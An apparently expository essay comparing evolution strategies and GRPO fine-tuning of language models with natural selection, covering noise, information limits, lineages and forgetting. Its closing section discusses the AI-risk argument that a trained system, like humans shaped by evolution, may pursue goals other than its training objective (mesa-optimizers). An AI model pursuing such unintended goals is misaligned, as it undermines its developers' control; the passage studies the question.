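Backpropagation starts at the output, where the slope of the loss is 2 × (3 − 5) = −4. The output is $c$ times the intermediate value $ax+b$, which equals 1. The slope for $c$ is therefore −4 × 1 = −4, and the slope for the intermediate value is −4 × 3 = −12. Since $b$ is simply added, its slope is also −12. Since $a$ is multiplied by $x$, its slope is −12 × 2 = −24. The slopes for $a$ and $b$ are both calculated from the same −12, and in a large network millions of parameters share such intermediate results.

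This sharing keeps the amount of computation low. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) estimates that the backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. Computing the loss and all its derivatives therefore takes about three times as much computation as the loss alone, whether the model has three parameters or four billion. The main drawback is memory use, because the backward pass needs the intermediate values from the forward pass. Methods that only run the network forward don't need to store these values, but *CurvZO* (Wang, Chen and Tang) points out that each run returns only a single number.

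Selection on a single score can favor harmful changes when they occur alongside a beneficial change that outweighs them. If a mutation raises $a$ by 0.01 and lowers $b$ and $c$ by 0.01 each, the loss falls from 4 to 3.92, even though the changes to $b$ and $c$ each raised it. An asexual organism would pass on all three changes together, while in a sexual organism recombination could separate them. Measuring the three slopes from scores would take three extra runs, each with one parameter changed, and a model with four billion parameters would need four billion extra runs.

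GRPO also receives only one reward per answer. Backpropagation assigns credit to parameters by computing how each one affects the probability of that answer, but it does not identify which steps of the argument earned the reward.

### The noise in a score-based step

ES averages its random perturbations, weighted by their z-scores. Suppose there are $d$ parameters and $N$ perturbations on a straight slope. Let $u_i$ be the component of perturbation $i$ along the gradient and $v_i$ its component in some other direction. Only $u_i$ affects the score, so the z-score is approximately $u_i$ itself. With a step size of $\alpha$, the movements in the two directions are

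$$\frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_i u_i^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_i u_iv_i.$$

The average of $u_i^2$ is 1, so the expected uphill movement is $\alpha$. The sideways movement averages zero, with a variance of $\alpha^2/N$. There are $d-1$ sideways directions, so by Pythagoras their combined length is typically $\alpha\sqrt{(d-1)/N}$. The ratio of noise to signal is therefore

$$\sqrt{\frac{d-1}{N}} \approx \sqrt{\frac dN}.$$

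With four billion parameters and 30 perturbations, the noise is about 11,500 times as large as the signal. Reducing the noise to the size of the signal would take about four billion perturbations per step, as many as testing each parameter separately.

Random error in the scores increases the ratio of sideways to uphill movement. In Dailey and colleagues' formula, if error accounts for half of the variance in scores, uphill movement falls by about 30 percent while sideways movement stays the same. Taking more steps lowers the ratio, because uphill movements add up while sideways ones partly cancel. After $T$ steps on a constant slope, the ratio is $\sqrt{d/(NT)}$, which is still about 1,150 to one when $T = 100$.

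### How much information selection can gain

Biologists have measured the limits of selection in bits, where one bit is enough to choose between two equally likely possibilities. In 1957 Haldane calculated how many deaths selection needs to spread an allele through a population. As *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011) explains, this number does not depend on the strength of selection, and Kimura noticed that, divided by the population size, it equals the information gained. For an allele that starts at a frequency of one in a thousand in a large population whose members each carry one copy of every gene, the deaths add up to $\ln 1000$, or 6.9, times the population size. The information gained is the same logarithm in base 2, $\log_2 1000$, or about 10 bits.

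In 1995 Worden proposed a speed limit for evolution. If each pair has $n$ offspring on average, the limit is about $\log_2(n/2)$ bits per generation, because a stable population keeps two of the $n$ offspring. *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* gives the example of a pair with 16 children, for which selection can supply at most 3 bits. Worden's limit applies to useful design information in the phenotype, averaged over the long term. *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (2022) notes that a species can exceed it for a while, for instance by regaining a complex organ it had lost.

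Recombination makes such limits doubtful. According to *On Non-Random Mating, Adaptive Evolution, and Information Theory*, David MacKay showed that populations gain information faster with recombination than without it. For example, suppose a genome has 10,000 independent genes, each with a good version at 75 percent frequency, and fitness depends on the number of good versions, which has a standard deviation of 43. If each pair has four offspring and only the fitter half breed, the average number of good versions rises by about 35 in the next generation, although Worden's formula allows only one bit.

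Asexual selection would produce the same gain at first, but in a population of 1,000, the best genome has only about 140 more good versions than the average. Once its descendants have taken over, further progress depends on new mutations, whereas recombination keeps recreating the differences between genomes that selection acts on.

Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, prove a more general limit. They define information as the difference, in bits, between the probabilities of a population's possible states with selection and without it. In each generation it can increase by at most

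$$kN C, \qquad C = \sum_i q_iw_i\log_2 w_i,$$

where $N$ is now the population size, $q_i$ and $w_i$ are the frequency and relative fitness of type $i$, and $k$ is 1 for asexual reproduction or 2 if selection acts on both parents. The cost $C$ measures how much fitness varies. The proof covers the standard models of drift, and it allows linked genes and frequency-dependent selection.

The factor $N$ makes this limit far higher than the earlier ones. Under the strongest possible selection, where only carriers of a new allele reproduce, the population gains one bit per unit of cost. Much of that selection only makes the allele spread faster, without affecting the final outcome. Weak selection mainly changes the odds of the final outcome and can gain up to $N$ bits per unit of cost. Kimura's and Worden's limits were so strict because their models did not include chance.

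Weak selection also maintains information more efficiently. In one simulation by Hledík and colleagues, a population of 40 maintained 88 bits spread over 1,000 genes with only 0.0012 bits of selection per generation. This result undermines the argument in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* that an unimportant gene needs as much selection to maintain as an important one.

With an effective population of 10,000 and a cost of 0.03 bits, the upper limit for a sexual species is 600 bits per generation. At that rate, selection could specify a tenth of the human genome in a million generations. Hledík and colleagues think this is unlikely to have happened, because some selection was probably strong and some reversed earlier gains.

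The same kind of accounting can be used to compare ES with GRPO, which uses backpropagation. In the main experiments of Hoy and colleagues, ES ran for 100 steps per task and scored 30 perturbed models on 200 problems at each step. If answers are simply right or wrong, each model's score has 201 possible values, or less than 8 bits, so the whole run received at most about 23,000 bits from its scores. GRPO graded about 40,000 answers, for at most 40,000 bits. The two methods received similar amounts of information about success, but GRPO had the advantage of using backpropagation to compute how each parameter affected the probability of each answer.

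### Why noisy steps can still work

Noise 11,500 times as large as the signal would be ruinous if every sideways movement harmed the model. Liang, Song and colleagues (2026) propose in *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning* that the reward curves appreciably in only a few directions, and that the number of these directions does not grow in proportion to the model's size. If 1,000 directions mattered, the noise within them would be about 6 times the signal, and the rest of the noise would barely change the reward.

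Earlier work makes this plausible. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta found in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) that adjusting a few combinations of parameters could work as well as adjusting all of them. *Neural Thickets* (2026) cites a more extreme result by Morris and colleagues, who taught a model mathematical reasoning tasks by updating only 13 parameters.

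Liang and colleagues tested models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and found that small populations contained improving perturbations at every size, but they did not measure the curvature itself. Their finding cannot fully explain why ES works, because Dailey and colleagues showed that ES can improve a model even when every perturbation makes it worse. Most of the noise does little damage, which is the more important part of the explanation.

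Accumulated noise may still do damage eventually. Liang and colleagues simulated a model with 128 parameters, 16 of them in steeply curved directions. The reward rose quickly as ES improved those 16, then fell as noise built up in the others. They saw a similar rise and fall when they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model with ES and with GRPO.

Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), however, prove in *HYPER-ES* that for a large enough model, even the best-aligned random perturbation in a limited population is almost at right angles to the gradient. With four billion parameters and 30 perturbations, the angle is typically about 89.998 degrees. They conclude that applying ES directly to large language models is ineffective and unstable.

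Gu and colleagues first use backpropagation to find useful directions. They run about seven GRPO steps on each of up to ten subsets of the data, then use an evolution strategy to combine the resulting changes. For the smallest model, this reduces the search to 960 numbers. They report an improvement of about 1 percent over GRPO with 10 percent fewer gradient updates.

The proof is correct, but the conclusion does not follow from it. A step almost at right angles to the gradient can still help if the component perpendicular to the gradient is harmless, and ES has matched GRPO on several tasks. The angle does show that ES is wasteful, which is a good reason to use backpropagation to find the directions when memory allows.

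### Similar accuracy, very different weights

Hoy and colleagues compared ES and GRPO on Qwen3 4B, a language model with four billion parameters. They used 200 training problems for each of four tasks: Countdown, mathematics, chemistry questions, and yes-or-no questions about a text (BoolQ). The table gives accuracy in percent and their estimate of the computation relative to GRPO.

| Task | Before training | GRPO | ES, 100 steps | ES, 300 steps |
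|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 20.5 | 74.5 | 75.1 | 78.6 |
| Mathematics | 61.8 | 68.8 | 72.4 | 74.0 |
| Chemistry | 63.4 | 74.9 | 68.1 | 76.5 |
| BoolQ | 83.7 | 86.6 | 87.2 | 88.1 |
| Computation | – | 1 | 3.7 | 11.2 |

They then trained the model on the four tasks in turn, with 100 ES steps for each. After the first task, ES had moved the weights a distance of 87.3 from their starting point, compared with 1.0 for GRPO. After the fourth, the distances were 173.0 for ES and 1.84 for GRPO. Across the four stages, ES moved the weights 87 to 107 times as far as GRPO did. ES changed nearly every weight, while about 88 percent of GRPO's changes were smaller than 0.00001.

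A random walk accounts for almost all of the distance under ES. If each step adds independent noise of length $\alpha\sqrt{d/N}$, the expected squared distance after $T$ steps is

$$\frac{\alpha^2Td}{N}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.00075$, this predicts distances of about 87 after 100 steps and 174 after 400, which almost exactly match the measured values. In separate runs of 500 steps, the squared distance grew at within 4 percent of the predicted rate, both for this model and for a Llama model with three billion parameters. Because z-scores fix the step length, replacing the rewards with random numbers would have moved the weights about as far. The weights trained with GRPO stopped moving away from their starting point after about 50 steps.

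ES and GRPO also changed the weights in nearly perpendicular directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.0001. Even so, when Hoy and colleagues mixed the two sets of weights in different proportions, the mixtures performed about as well as the originals or better. This fits the idea that the two solutions differ mostly in directions that do not affect performance on the task.

Hoy and colleagues suggest that both methods make a similar useful change, to which ES adds a random walk. The cosine similarity between the two changes casts some doubt on this. The ES change is 87 times as long as GRPO's, so if it contained all of GRPO's change, the similarity would be about 1/87, or 0.011. The measured value is about a hundred times smaller. Either the methods found partly different ways to improve, or much of GRPO's change, like much of ES's, was unnecessary.

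### The dispute over forgetting

A direction that doesn't matter for the training task may matter for the model's other abilities. After training on all four tasks, the ES model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had fallen from 77.5 to 73.8 percent, while the GRPO model's had risen to 78.3. But on an instruction-following test, the ES model gained 2.2 points and the GRPO model lost 1.3.

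Abdi, Gupta and colleagues had reported a more serious problem in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026). They trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on Countdown and tested it on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a text. With ES, Countdown accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling and ended about 10 percent below its best value. With GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable. They attributed the decline to ES's changes to the weights, which were about a thousand times as large as GRPO's and affected nearly every weight.

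Abdi and colleagues also found GRPO slightly more accurate than ES on most tasks, contrary to Qiu and colleagues. For example, with Llama 3.2 1B on Countdown, both teams got similar results with ES (15.2 and 16.8 percent), but Abdi and colleagues reached 37.6 percent with GRPO, while the best gradient-based result of Qiu and colleagues was 14.5 percent. This suggests that at least part of the advantage Qiu and colleagues reported for ES came from a weak GRPO baseline.

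Schweighofer, Hayes and colleagues, including Qiu, replied in *Overcoming Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning with Evolution Strategies* (2026) that the losses are often temporary. In one of their runs, HellaSwag accuracy fell by 8 points over 300 steps and then recovered. GRPO also caused considerable forgetting when they trained a model on logic problems. Across their main comparisons, the median change on other tasks was a loss of 2.5 points for ES and a gain of 0.3 for GRPO.

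Two changes reduced the losses. Larger populations shorten the random walk, and "anchored weight decay" pulls the weights back towards their starting values after each step. The table shows the average changes in accuracy, in percentage points, after training a three-billion-parameter model on Countdown.

| Method | Countdown | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| ES, 30 perturbations | +45.3 | −5.2 |
| ES, 128 perturbations | +48.6 | −0.6 |
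| ES, 256 perturbations | +48.4 | +0.3 |
| ES, 30 perturbations, with anchored decay (squared penalty) | +43.8 | −1.0 |

The losses on other tasks varied widely between runs, so the exact figures are uncertain. But both remedies reduce the random walk and both reduced the average loss, which supports the random-walk explanation. Anchored decay added only 1 to 2 percent to the running time, while using 256 perturbations instead of 30 requires more than eight times as many model evaluations per step.

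Schweighofer and colleagues are also right that the distance the weights move does not by itself determine how much a model forgets. Even with 256 perturbations, ES moved the weights more than ten times as far as GRPO, yet it changed the model's answers on other tasks by a similar amount. Their claim that the losses are temporary has weaker support. Some skills recovered during training, but the average loss with 30 perturbations was still 5.2 points at the end, and an unanchored random walk has no mechanism for returning the weights to their starting values.

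Where fitness is linear in the parameters, the expected ES step is exactly a gradient step, but this equality doesn't account for most of the differences between ES and GRPO in these experiments. ES used several times as much computation to reach similar accuracy, and its noise changed billions of weights that the training task did not constrain. An engineer choosing between them needs to compare computation and side effects directly, because the shared expected direction determines neither.

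## Searching with a population and searching along one trajectory

A training run follows one parameter vector, while a biological population contains many genotypes that evolve at the same time. However, Grimmer proves that under certain conditions an evolving population is the sum of many separate trajectories, each of which can resemble a training run.

### Splitting a population into lineages

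Grimmer's model describes an asexual population so large that chance averages out. A genotype is a list $\theta$ of real numbers, and its fitness $F(\theta)$ does not depend on how common any genotype is. In each generation, selection multiplies every genotype's frequency by its fitness. Mutation then adds normally distributed noise with variance $\mu^2$ to each number in each offspring's genotype.

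Apart from the division that makes the frequencies add up to 1, both steps are linear. One can therefore divide the population into any groups, let each evolve alone, and add the results to get exactly what the whole population would have become. Each group and its descendants form a lineage, whose weight in the total is multiplied by its mean fitness every generation. If one lineage has a mean fitness of 1.02 and another 1.00, the weight of the first relative to the second grows by a factor of about 20,000 in 500 generations.

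Suppose that a lineage is a small normal cloud of genotypes with mean $\theta$ and covariance matrix $V$. Selection moves the mean by $V\nabla\ln F(\theta)$, and mutation widens the cloud to $V+\mu^2I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. The cloud would soon be too wide for the gradient at its centre to describe it. Grimmer therefore divides it into smaller clouds with covariance $V'$ and follows one of them, chosen at random. The centres of the smaller clouds are scattered, and this scatter accounts for the variance that each small cloud lacks. The update is

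$$\theta' = \theta + V\,\nabla\ln F(\theta) + \xi, \qquad W = \mu^2I-(V'-V),$$

where $\xi$ is normally distributed noise with mean zero and covariance $W$. This is gradient ascent on log fitness with $V$ as the preconditioner. If the environment varies between generations, so does $F$, and the update becomes preconditioned SGD with added noise.

For one trait with $\mu^2 = 0.01$ and variance $V = 0.04$, keeping $V$ constant requires noise with a variance of 0.01. Reducing $V$ to 0.03 requires noise with a variance of 0.02, and letting it rise to 0.05 requires no noise. $V$ cannot rise further in one generation, so the learning rate can rise by at most $\mu^2$ per step.

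Grimmer calls this noise genetic drift, but unlike the usual formula for drift, $W$ does not include population size. The total population changes deterministically, and the noise comes from following one random part of it. The division into lineages is exact, but the update is an approximation. It is accurate only when the cloud is narrow enough that log fitness is nearly quadratic across it and the curvature of log fitness has little effect. For wider clouds, the formula includes the curvature and becomes a damped version of Newton's method.

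### A maze and a change to Adam

Grimmer illustrates the two views with a maze in a space of two traits. Fitness is uniform in the corridors, zero in the walls, and higher beyond the exit. A population that starts in a far corner spreads along the corridors by mutation and reaches the exit without relying on chance. Sewall Wright had argued that a population needs random drift to cross a region of uniform fitness.

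The gradient in a corridor is zero, so a single lineage there moves only through the noise $\xi$. Nearly every lineage eventually wanders out. But if the simulation always follows the central part of the cloud instead of a random part, the lineage stays where it is, as it would under gradient descent without noise.

Grimmer points out that the total population escapes exactly as fast as its fastest lineage. But an infinite population always has a luckier lineage, so this result is little help in estimating real escape times, which depend on how many individuals are exploring the maze.

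Adam does not fit the update because its momentum can move the parameters even where the current gradient is zero. Let $f$ be the current gradient of log fitness, $m$ the running average of earlier gradients, and $D$ Adam's diagonal matrix of step sizes. Grimmer multiplies the momentum term by

$$d = \frac{m^{\top}Df}{m^{\top}Dm}.$$

If the current gradient equals the average, $d$ is 1 and the momentum is unchanged. If the current gradient is zero, $d$ is zero and momentum has no effect, and if the gradient has reversed, $d$ is negative. In the corresponding population, there is extra variance in the direction of earlier progress, so selection acts more strongly along that direction.

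The modified algorithm also adds noise with covariance $W$ and calculates $D$ only from earlier gradients, because the cloud must have its shape before selection acts on it. In a standard test with a narrow, curved ridge, both Adam and the modified version climbed it. Noisy gradient ascent with a single small learning rate mostly wandered at random.

### Selection between lineages

The theorem doesn't require a lineage to follow the gradient. If every cloud is a single genotype, $V$ is zero and each lineage is an unguided random walk. Adding up these walks with the right weights still gives the same population. At the other extreme, one lineage contains the whole population. The choice of lineages only determines how much selection happens within them and how much between them. Grimmer's result therefore shows that both SGD with suitable noise and an unguided random walk can be part of a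 faithful simulation of evolution.

A single training run leaves out selection between lineages, which can account for most of a population's climb. Suppose that log fitness rises by 0.1 per unit of a trait, and that $\mu^2$ and $V$ are both 0.01. In 100 generations, the average lineage climbs 0.1 units, but the mean of an infinite population climbs about 5 units, because lineages that happened to mutate upwards come to outweigh the rest. Only about one lineage in 2.7 million climbs that far, so a population of a few thousand would climb more slowly.

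For the same reason, the ancestors of living organisms are not typical of their time. Suppose one cell divides once in a day and another divides three times. The average is two divisions, but the cells leave ten descendants, as many as if each had divided 2.3 times. Eight of the ten come from the faster cell. *A unified framework for measuring selection on cellular lineages and traits* calls the excess of 2.3 over the average of two a growth rate gain. *The two-clock problem in population dynamics* (2025) distinguishes lineages followed forwards in time from ancestral lineages, which are skewed towards the successful.

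A training run corresponds to a lineage followed forward in time. An engineer who starts ten runs and keeps the best one adds one round of selection between lineages.

### Lineages that affect one another

Grimmer's split fails under recombination, because an offspring can have parents from two lineages, and under frequency-dependent selection, because a lineage's fitness then depends on other lineages. *Dynamics of lineages in adaptation to a gradual environmental change* (2021) explains that competition makes the history of a typical individual hard to calculate, since that history depends on past competitors whose lineages may be extinct. The paper substitutes a simpler process without this dependence. *Ancestral lineages under horizontal trait transfer* (2026) uses a similar substitute for populations in which individuals pass traits directly to one another.

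Even with fixed fitnesses, lineages in a finite population of constant size are not independent. *Ancestral processes with selection* notes that every birth in the Moran model comes with a death, so one lineage can grow only if another shrinks.

Frequency dependence also allows a population to hold several solutions for a long time. In an experiment that began in 1988, biologists have kept 12 populations of the bacterium *E. coli* in the same environment for more than 60,000 generations. *Coexisting ecotypes in long-term evolution emerged from interacting trade-offs* describes two types that arose in one of these populations and coexisted for more than 14,000 generations while both continued to evolve.

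If their fitnesses had been fixed, an advantage of 0.1 percent would have changed their ratio by a factor of about a million in that time. *Correlated Allele Frequency Changes Reveal Clonal Structure and Selection* attributes such long coexistence to ecological interactions. Experiments in one population have shown that types do better when rare.

### Crossing fitness valleys

Sometimes a mutation is harmful alone but beneficial together with a second one. A large population can acquire the pair without first getting worse as a whole, because a few carriers of the first mutation are usually present and one of them may acquire the second. Biologists call this stochastic tunnelling. Ochs and Desai (2015), in *The competition between simple and complex evolutionary trajectories in asexual populations*, give a formula for how often successful pairs arise per generation:

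$$N\mu_1\times\frac{2\mu_2s}{\delta}.$$

Here $N$ is the population size, $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the rates of the two mutations, $\delta$ is the fitness lost from the first mutation alone, and $s$ is the fitness gained from having both. The formula applies when $\delta$ is much larger than $2\sqrt{\mu_2s}$. A new single mutant and its descendants number about $1/\delta$ in total before they die out. Each acquires the second mutation with probability $\mu_2$, and each double mutant escapes extinction with probability about $2s$.

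Suppose that two mutations each occur at a rate of one in a million, and that the first alone lowers fitness by 1 percent but both together raise it by 5 percent. A population of a million then crosses this fitness valley about once in 100,000 generations, and a population of 100 million about once in 1,000. At any time only about one individual in 10,000 carries the harmful mutation, so mean fitness hardly falls. Gradient descent in small steps would stay on the original peak. Noise could carry SGD across, but SGD has only one parameter vector, which would have to pass through the worse region.

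A larger population can be less likely to cross the valley. Ochs and Desai add a second option, a mutation that helps immediately but rules out the better pair. If this mutation has an advantage of 2 percent and the other numbers stay the same, their formulas imply that a population of 100 crosses the valley about 6 percent of the time, compared with about 0.03 percent for a population of 10,000. In the small population, the harmful mutation can take over by drift. Crossing becomes more likely again in very large populations, because double mutants appear before the immediately helpful mutation has taken over.

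The timing of mutations and the subdivision of a population also affect how fast it adapts. *Punctuated mutagenesis promotes multi-step evolutionary adaptation in human cancers* calculates that, when mutation is rare, concentrating the same number of mutations in bursts that take up a tenth of the time makes two-step adaptations ten times as frequent. Bitbol and Schwab (2014) show in *Quantifying the Role of Population Subdivision in Evolution on Rugged Fitness Landscapes* that a subdivided asexual population can cross a fitness valley as fast as its fastest group. The speed-up is large only if the groups are small enough for drift to spread the harmful mutation through one of them. Subdivision resembles starting many noisy training runs and keeping the first to succeed.

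Recombination breaks up beneficial combinations of mutations as well as assembling them, which can prevent a population from crossing a fitness valley. *FFPopSim* (2012) simulates a valley in which four mutations are beneficial only when combined. With low mutation rates, crossing becomes practically impossible once the recombination rate exceeds the benefit of the full combination.

### Good mutations that lose

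Asexual populations also lose beneficial mutations when their carriers compete with each other, an effect biologists call clonal interference. Suppose two mutants each start at 1 percent of a population, with growth-rate advantages of 5 and 8 percent per generation. The weaker mutant rises to about 8 percent after 64 generations, then declines as its competitor raises the population's mean fitness. By generation 200 it has fallen to 0.25 percent, whereas without the competitor it would have reached 99.6 percent.

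Kvitek and Sherlock (2013) observed competition between mutations directly in *Whole Genome, Whole Population Sequencing Reveals That Loss of Signaling Networks*. They sequenced three yeast populations about every 70 generations over 448 generations and found 117 mutations that had reached a frequency of at least about 1 percent. Of these, 74 later declined, and 42 of those had disappeared by the end. Mutations took over completely in only one population, where four did so in a single lineage. Some of the 74 that declined may have been neutral, but 53 were in genes that had mutated more than once, which suggests that most were beneficial.

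*Host-Specific Adaptation of Legionella pneumophila to Single and Multiple Hosts* reports that of 1,500 bacterial mutations that reached 5 percent frequency, only 91 took over. It lists clonal interference as one of several possible reasons.

A gradient step avoids this waste by applying many improvements to the same parameter vector. In this respect a training run is more like a sexual population, where recombination can bring beneficial mutations together, as *Microbial Experimental Evolution* explains. However, *Clonal interference and changing selective pressures shape the escape of SARS-CoV-2* finds that competing branches of the virus displaced mutations that helped it evade antibodies, even though the virus can recombine.

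### Machine-learning methods with lasting populations

Population-based training keeps several networks and trains each by gradient descent with its own settings, such as the learning rate. At intervals, the program replaces the worst networks with copies of the best and slightly changes the copies' settings. This resembles Grimmer's picture, with gradient steps within lineages and selection between them. The population can lose diversity quickly. If copies of the 4 best of 20 networks replace the 4 worst in each round, one network's descendants can make up the whole population after six rounds.

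Quality-diversity search prevents such takeovers by making solutions compete only with others of the same kind. For example, a program might sort a robot's gaits by how much they use each leg and keep the fastest gait of each kind. A slow gait that spares one leg then survives, and may be useful if that leg breaks. Modifying it may also produce a better gait that the program could not have reached from the current fastest one, so the search can cross valleys.

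ES discards its offspring after each step, so it has no lasting population and no offspring can acquire a second mutation. Large perturbations can still carry ES across some gaps, but it cannot keep one solution on each side of a gap.

### More problems solved in repeated attempts

Two papers from 2026 nevertheless find that language models trained with ES solve more problems than those trained with GRPO when given many attempts. The measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ answers is correct. In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave the two methods about the same amount of computation. They trained the first three models in the table on grade-school mathematics and tested them on six varied tasks. They trained the fourth on harder mathematics and tested it on four sets of competition-style problems. The table shows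 average accuracy in percent with 1 attempt and with 32.

| Model | Before training, 1 / 32 | GRPO, 1 / 32 | ES, 1 / 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 41.0 / 80.2 | 42.9 / 79.9 | 41.5 / 80.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 44.1 / 78.6 | 47.1 / 77.0 | 45.9 / 80.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 60.1 / 83.0 | 61.0 / 81.5 | 59.6 / 83.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 47.7 / 77.4 | 52.9 / 78.0 | 49.9 / 78.9 |

For all four models, GRPO did best with one attempt and ES did best with 32. But with 32 attempts, ES improved on the original model by only 0.1 to 1.8 points.

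Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in *Beyond the Best Guess*, with models of up to 32 billion parameters. On grade-school mathematics, ES usually overtook reinforcement learning when models were allowed about two attempts at each problem. On three harder tests, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model gained 84 problems and lost 24 with ES, while it gained 52 and lost 106 with reinforcement learning. This comparison used a published model that another team had trained, so the two models may have differed in more than the training method.

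Ba and colleagues' explanation is that the perturbed models in a population differ in which problems they can solve. One answer from each is therefore at least as likely to include a correct one as the same number of answers from a single model with the same average accuracy. For example, if two models solve a problem 90 and 10 percent of the time, one answer from each will include a correct one 91 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for two answers from a model with 50 percent accuracy.

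The perturbed models have this advantage, but all 32 answers in the test come from the central model. Ba and colleagues prove that the central model improves if its success rates stay close enough to those of a mixture of the perturbed models, weighted by reward. The condition is strict. If the mixture's pass@32 is 2 points above that of the model before the update, the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the success rates of the mixture and the updated central model must be below about one millionth. The central model might improve without meeting this condition, but the proof does not cover that case.

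Hayes and colleagues instead credit ES's tendency to favor parameters that tolerate perturbation, and they argue that reinforcement learning concentrates probability on a few answers. The same concentration occurs in the simple softmax models, where the most common good answer gains probability at the expense of equally good ones. Consistent with this, Ba and colleagues found that the randomness of one model's answers fell substantially under GRPO but changed little under ES.

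These explanations seem more likely than one based on population diversity, though neither paper isolates the cause. GRPO also improved single-attempt accuracy more in Ba and colleagues' experiments, so part of the difference may come from how much each method had sharpened the model. Comparing the methods at equal single-attempt accuracy would help separate these effects.

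## What the correspondences imply for arguments about AI risk

The results so far describe how selection and training change a population or a model. A well-known argument about AI risk uses the comparison to predict what a trained system will pursue. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Natural selection favoured traits only for their effect on reproductive success.
2. It produced humans, who pursue many other things and often use contraception.
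3. Training resembles natural selection in the relevant respect.
4. A trained AI system may therefore pursue something other than its training objective.

In 2019, Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced terms for cases in which one optimizer produces another. A base optimizer, such as evolution or gradient descent, searches for systems that score well. It may find a mesa-optimizer, a system that itself searches for ways to reach a goal, as people do. That goal can differ from the base optimizer's objective. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that "Humans don't explicitly pursue inclusive genetic fitness", a measure of reproductive success that also counts help given to relatives. Nate Soares argued that year that a system's abilities may carry over to new situations when its intended goals do not. In the chapter "You Don't Get What You Train For" of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone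 Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares discuss the human taste for sugar, which once led people to energy-rich food and now also leads them to artificial sweeteners.

Critics mostly reject the premise that training resembles selection. Quintin Pope argues that evolution shaped the brain's learning process and built-in rewards, whereas people learn their values during their lives. Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, took a similar view when CuriousApe11 (2023) asked in *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* why people compare the two processes. Nora Belrose and Pope add that developers have much finer control than evolution had, because they can calculate how every parameter affects an objective they choose.

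A mathematical equivalence could support part of the disputed premise, but it concerns only the update rule. The argument also depends on what the rule updates, what the objective rewards and how much circumstances change afterwards.

### Genomes, brains and weights

Suppose a gene $g$ sets how rewarding sweetness feels, a child learns eating habits $h$ from that reward, and fitness $W$ depends on the habits. By the chain rule, the slope of fitness with respect to the gene is

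$$\frac{dW}{dg} = \frac{dW}{dh}\,\frac{dh}{dg}.$$

Selection can change the habits only through $dh/dg$, the gene's effect on what the child learns. If children in some culture learn the same habits whatever their genes, $dh/dg$ is zero, and selection on this gene cannot change the habits, even if they are ruinous. Backpropagation, by contrast, updates the weights that produce the model's behaviour.

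The general proof that small mutations follow a gradient on average applies to any list of continuous numbers, whether they describe a genome that builds a learner or the weights of a network. The proof therefore cannot show that a genome affects a brain's goals in the same way as weights affect a network's outputs, which is the point Pope and Byrnes dispute.

CuriousApe11 suggests comparing gradient descent with the rules by which synapses change during a lifetime. On this view, evolution corresponds to the engineers' choice of architecture, starting weights and learning rule. Byrnes broadly agrees. He notes that other researchers, such as Steven Pinker, give learning within a lifetime a smaller role, and he thinks Yudkowsky and Soares are closer to that view. If much of human motivation is innate, the genome resembles a network's weights more closely.

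The best comparison may also depend on the AI system. A language model adapts to the text it is given without changing its weights. This can be compared to learning within a lifetime, with training as the counterpart of evolution. Charlie Steiner, another respondent, points out that future systems may do much more learning of this kind. The evolutionary comparison would then become more apt, though for reasons unrelated to the limit proofs.

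### What the objective leaves open

The gradient depends only on the examples in training, so some critics go too far when they conclude that gradient descent lets developers shape a model's motives directly.

Suppose a model estimates the value of a food as $a$ times its sweetness plus $b$ times its nourishment. The correct value is the nourishment alone, but in every training example the two are equal. For a food with one unit of each, the loss is $(a+b-1)^2$, which is zero whenever $a+b=1$. Gradient descent in small steps from $(a, b) = (0, 0)$ ends at (0.5, 0.5). The trained model makes no errors on the training examples, but it values an artificial sweetener, with one unit of sweetness and no nourishment, at 0.5 instead of 0. If training starts at (0.8, 0), it ends at (0.9, 0.1), and the model values the sweetener at 0.9.

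Selection on the same score also leaves $a-b$ undetermined, but the two processes affect it differently. Every SGD step changes $a$ and $b$ by the same amount, so $a-b$ keeps its starting value. Under the Metropolis scheme of Whitelam and colleagues, each accepted mutation changes $a-b$ at random. With mutations of size 0.01, $a-b$ typically changes by about 1.4 over 10,000 accepted mutations. When both processes start at (0, 0), SGD always gives the sweetener a value of 0.5, while runs of mutation and selection give values that typically differ from 0.5 by about 0.7.

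The limit proofs have a serious limitation as support for the risk argument. They show that evolution and training move in the same direction where the objective has a slope. But a system's behavior in unfamiliar conditions can depend on directions in which the objective is flat. In those directions, the starting point and the noise determine the outcome, and both can differ between evolution and training.

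Developers can also change the objective. If sweeteners make up half of the training examples in the model above, the average loss becomes

$$\tfrac12(a+b-1)^2+\tfrac12a^2,$$

which has its only minimum at $a=0$ and $b=1$. Evolution had no designer who could foresee artificial sweeteners and add them to the ancestral diet. This is a real advantage for developers, but it only helps with differences they think of and can grade correctly.

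Human evolution and language model training also differ in the variants available to them. Selection can only spread variants that exist, and early humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so an inherited wish to maximize it was probably never among them. A language model is trained on text about machine learning, graders and rewards before reinforcement learning begins. The human example is therefore weak evidence about whether a language model will come to pursue its reward.

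### When circumstances change

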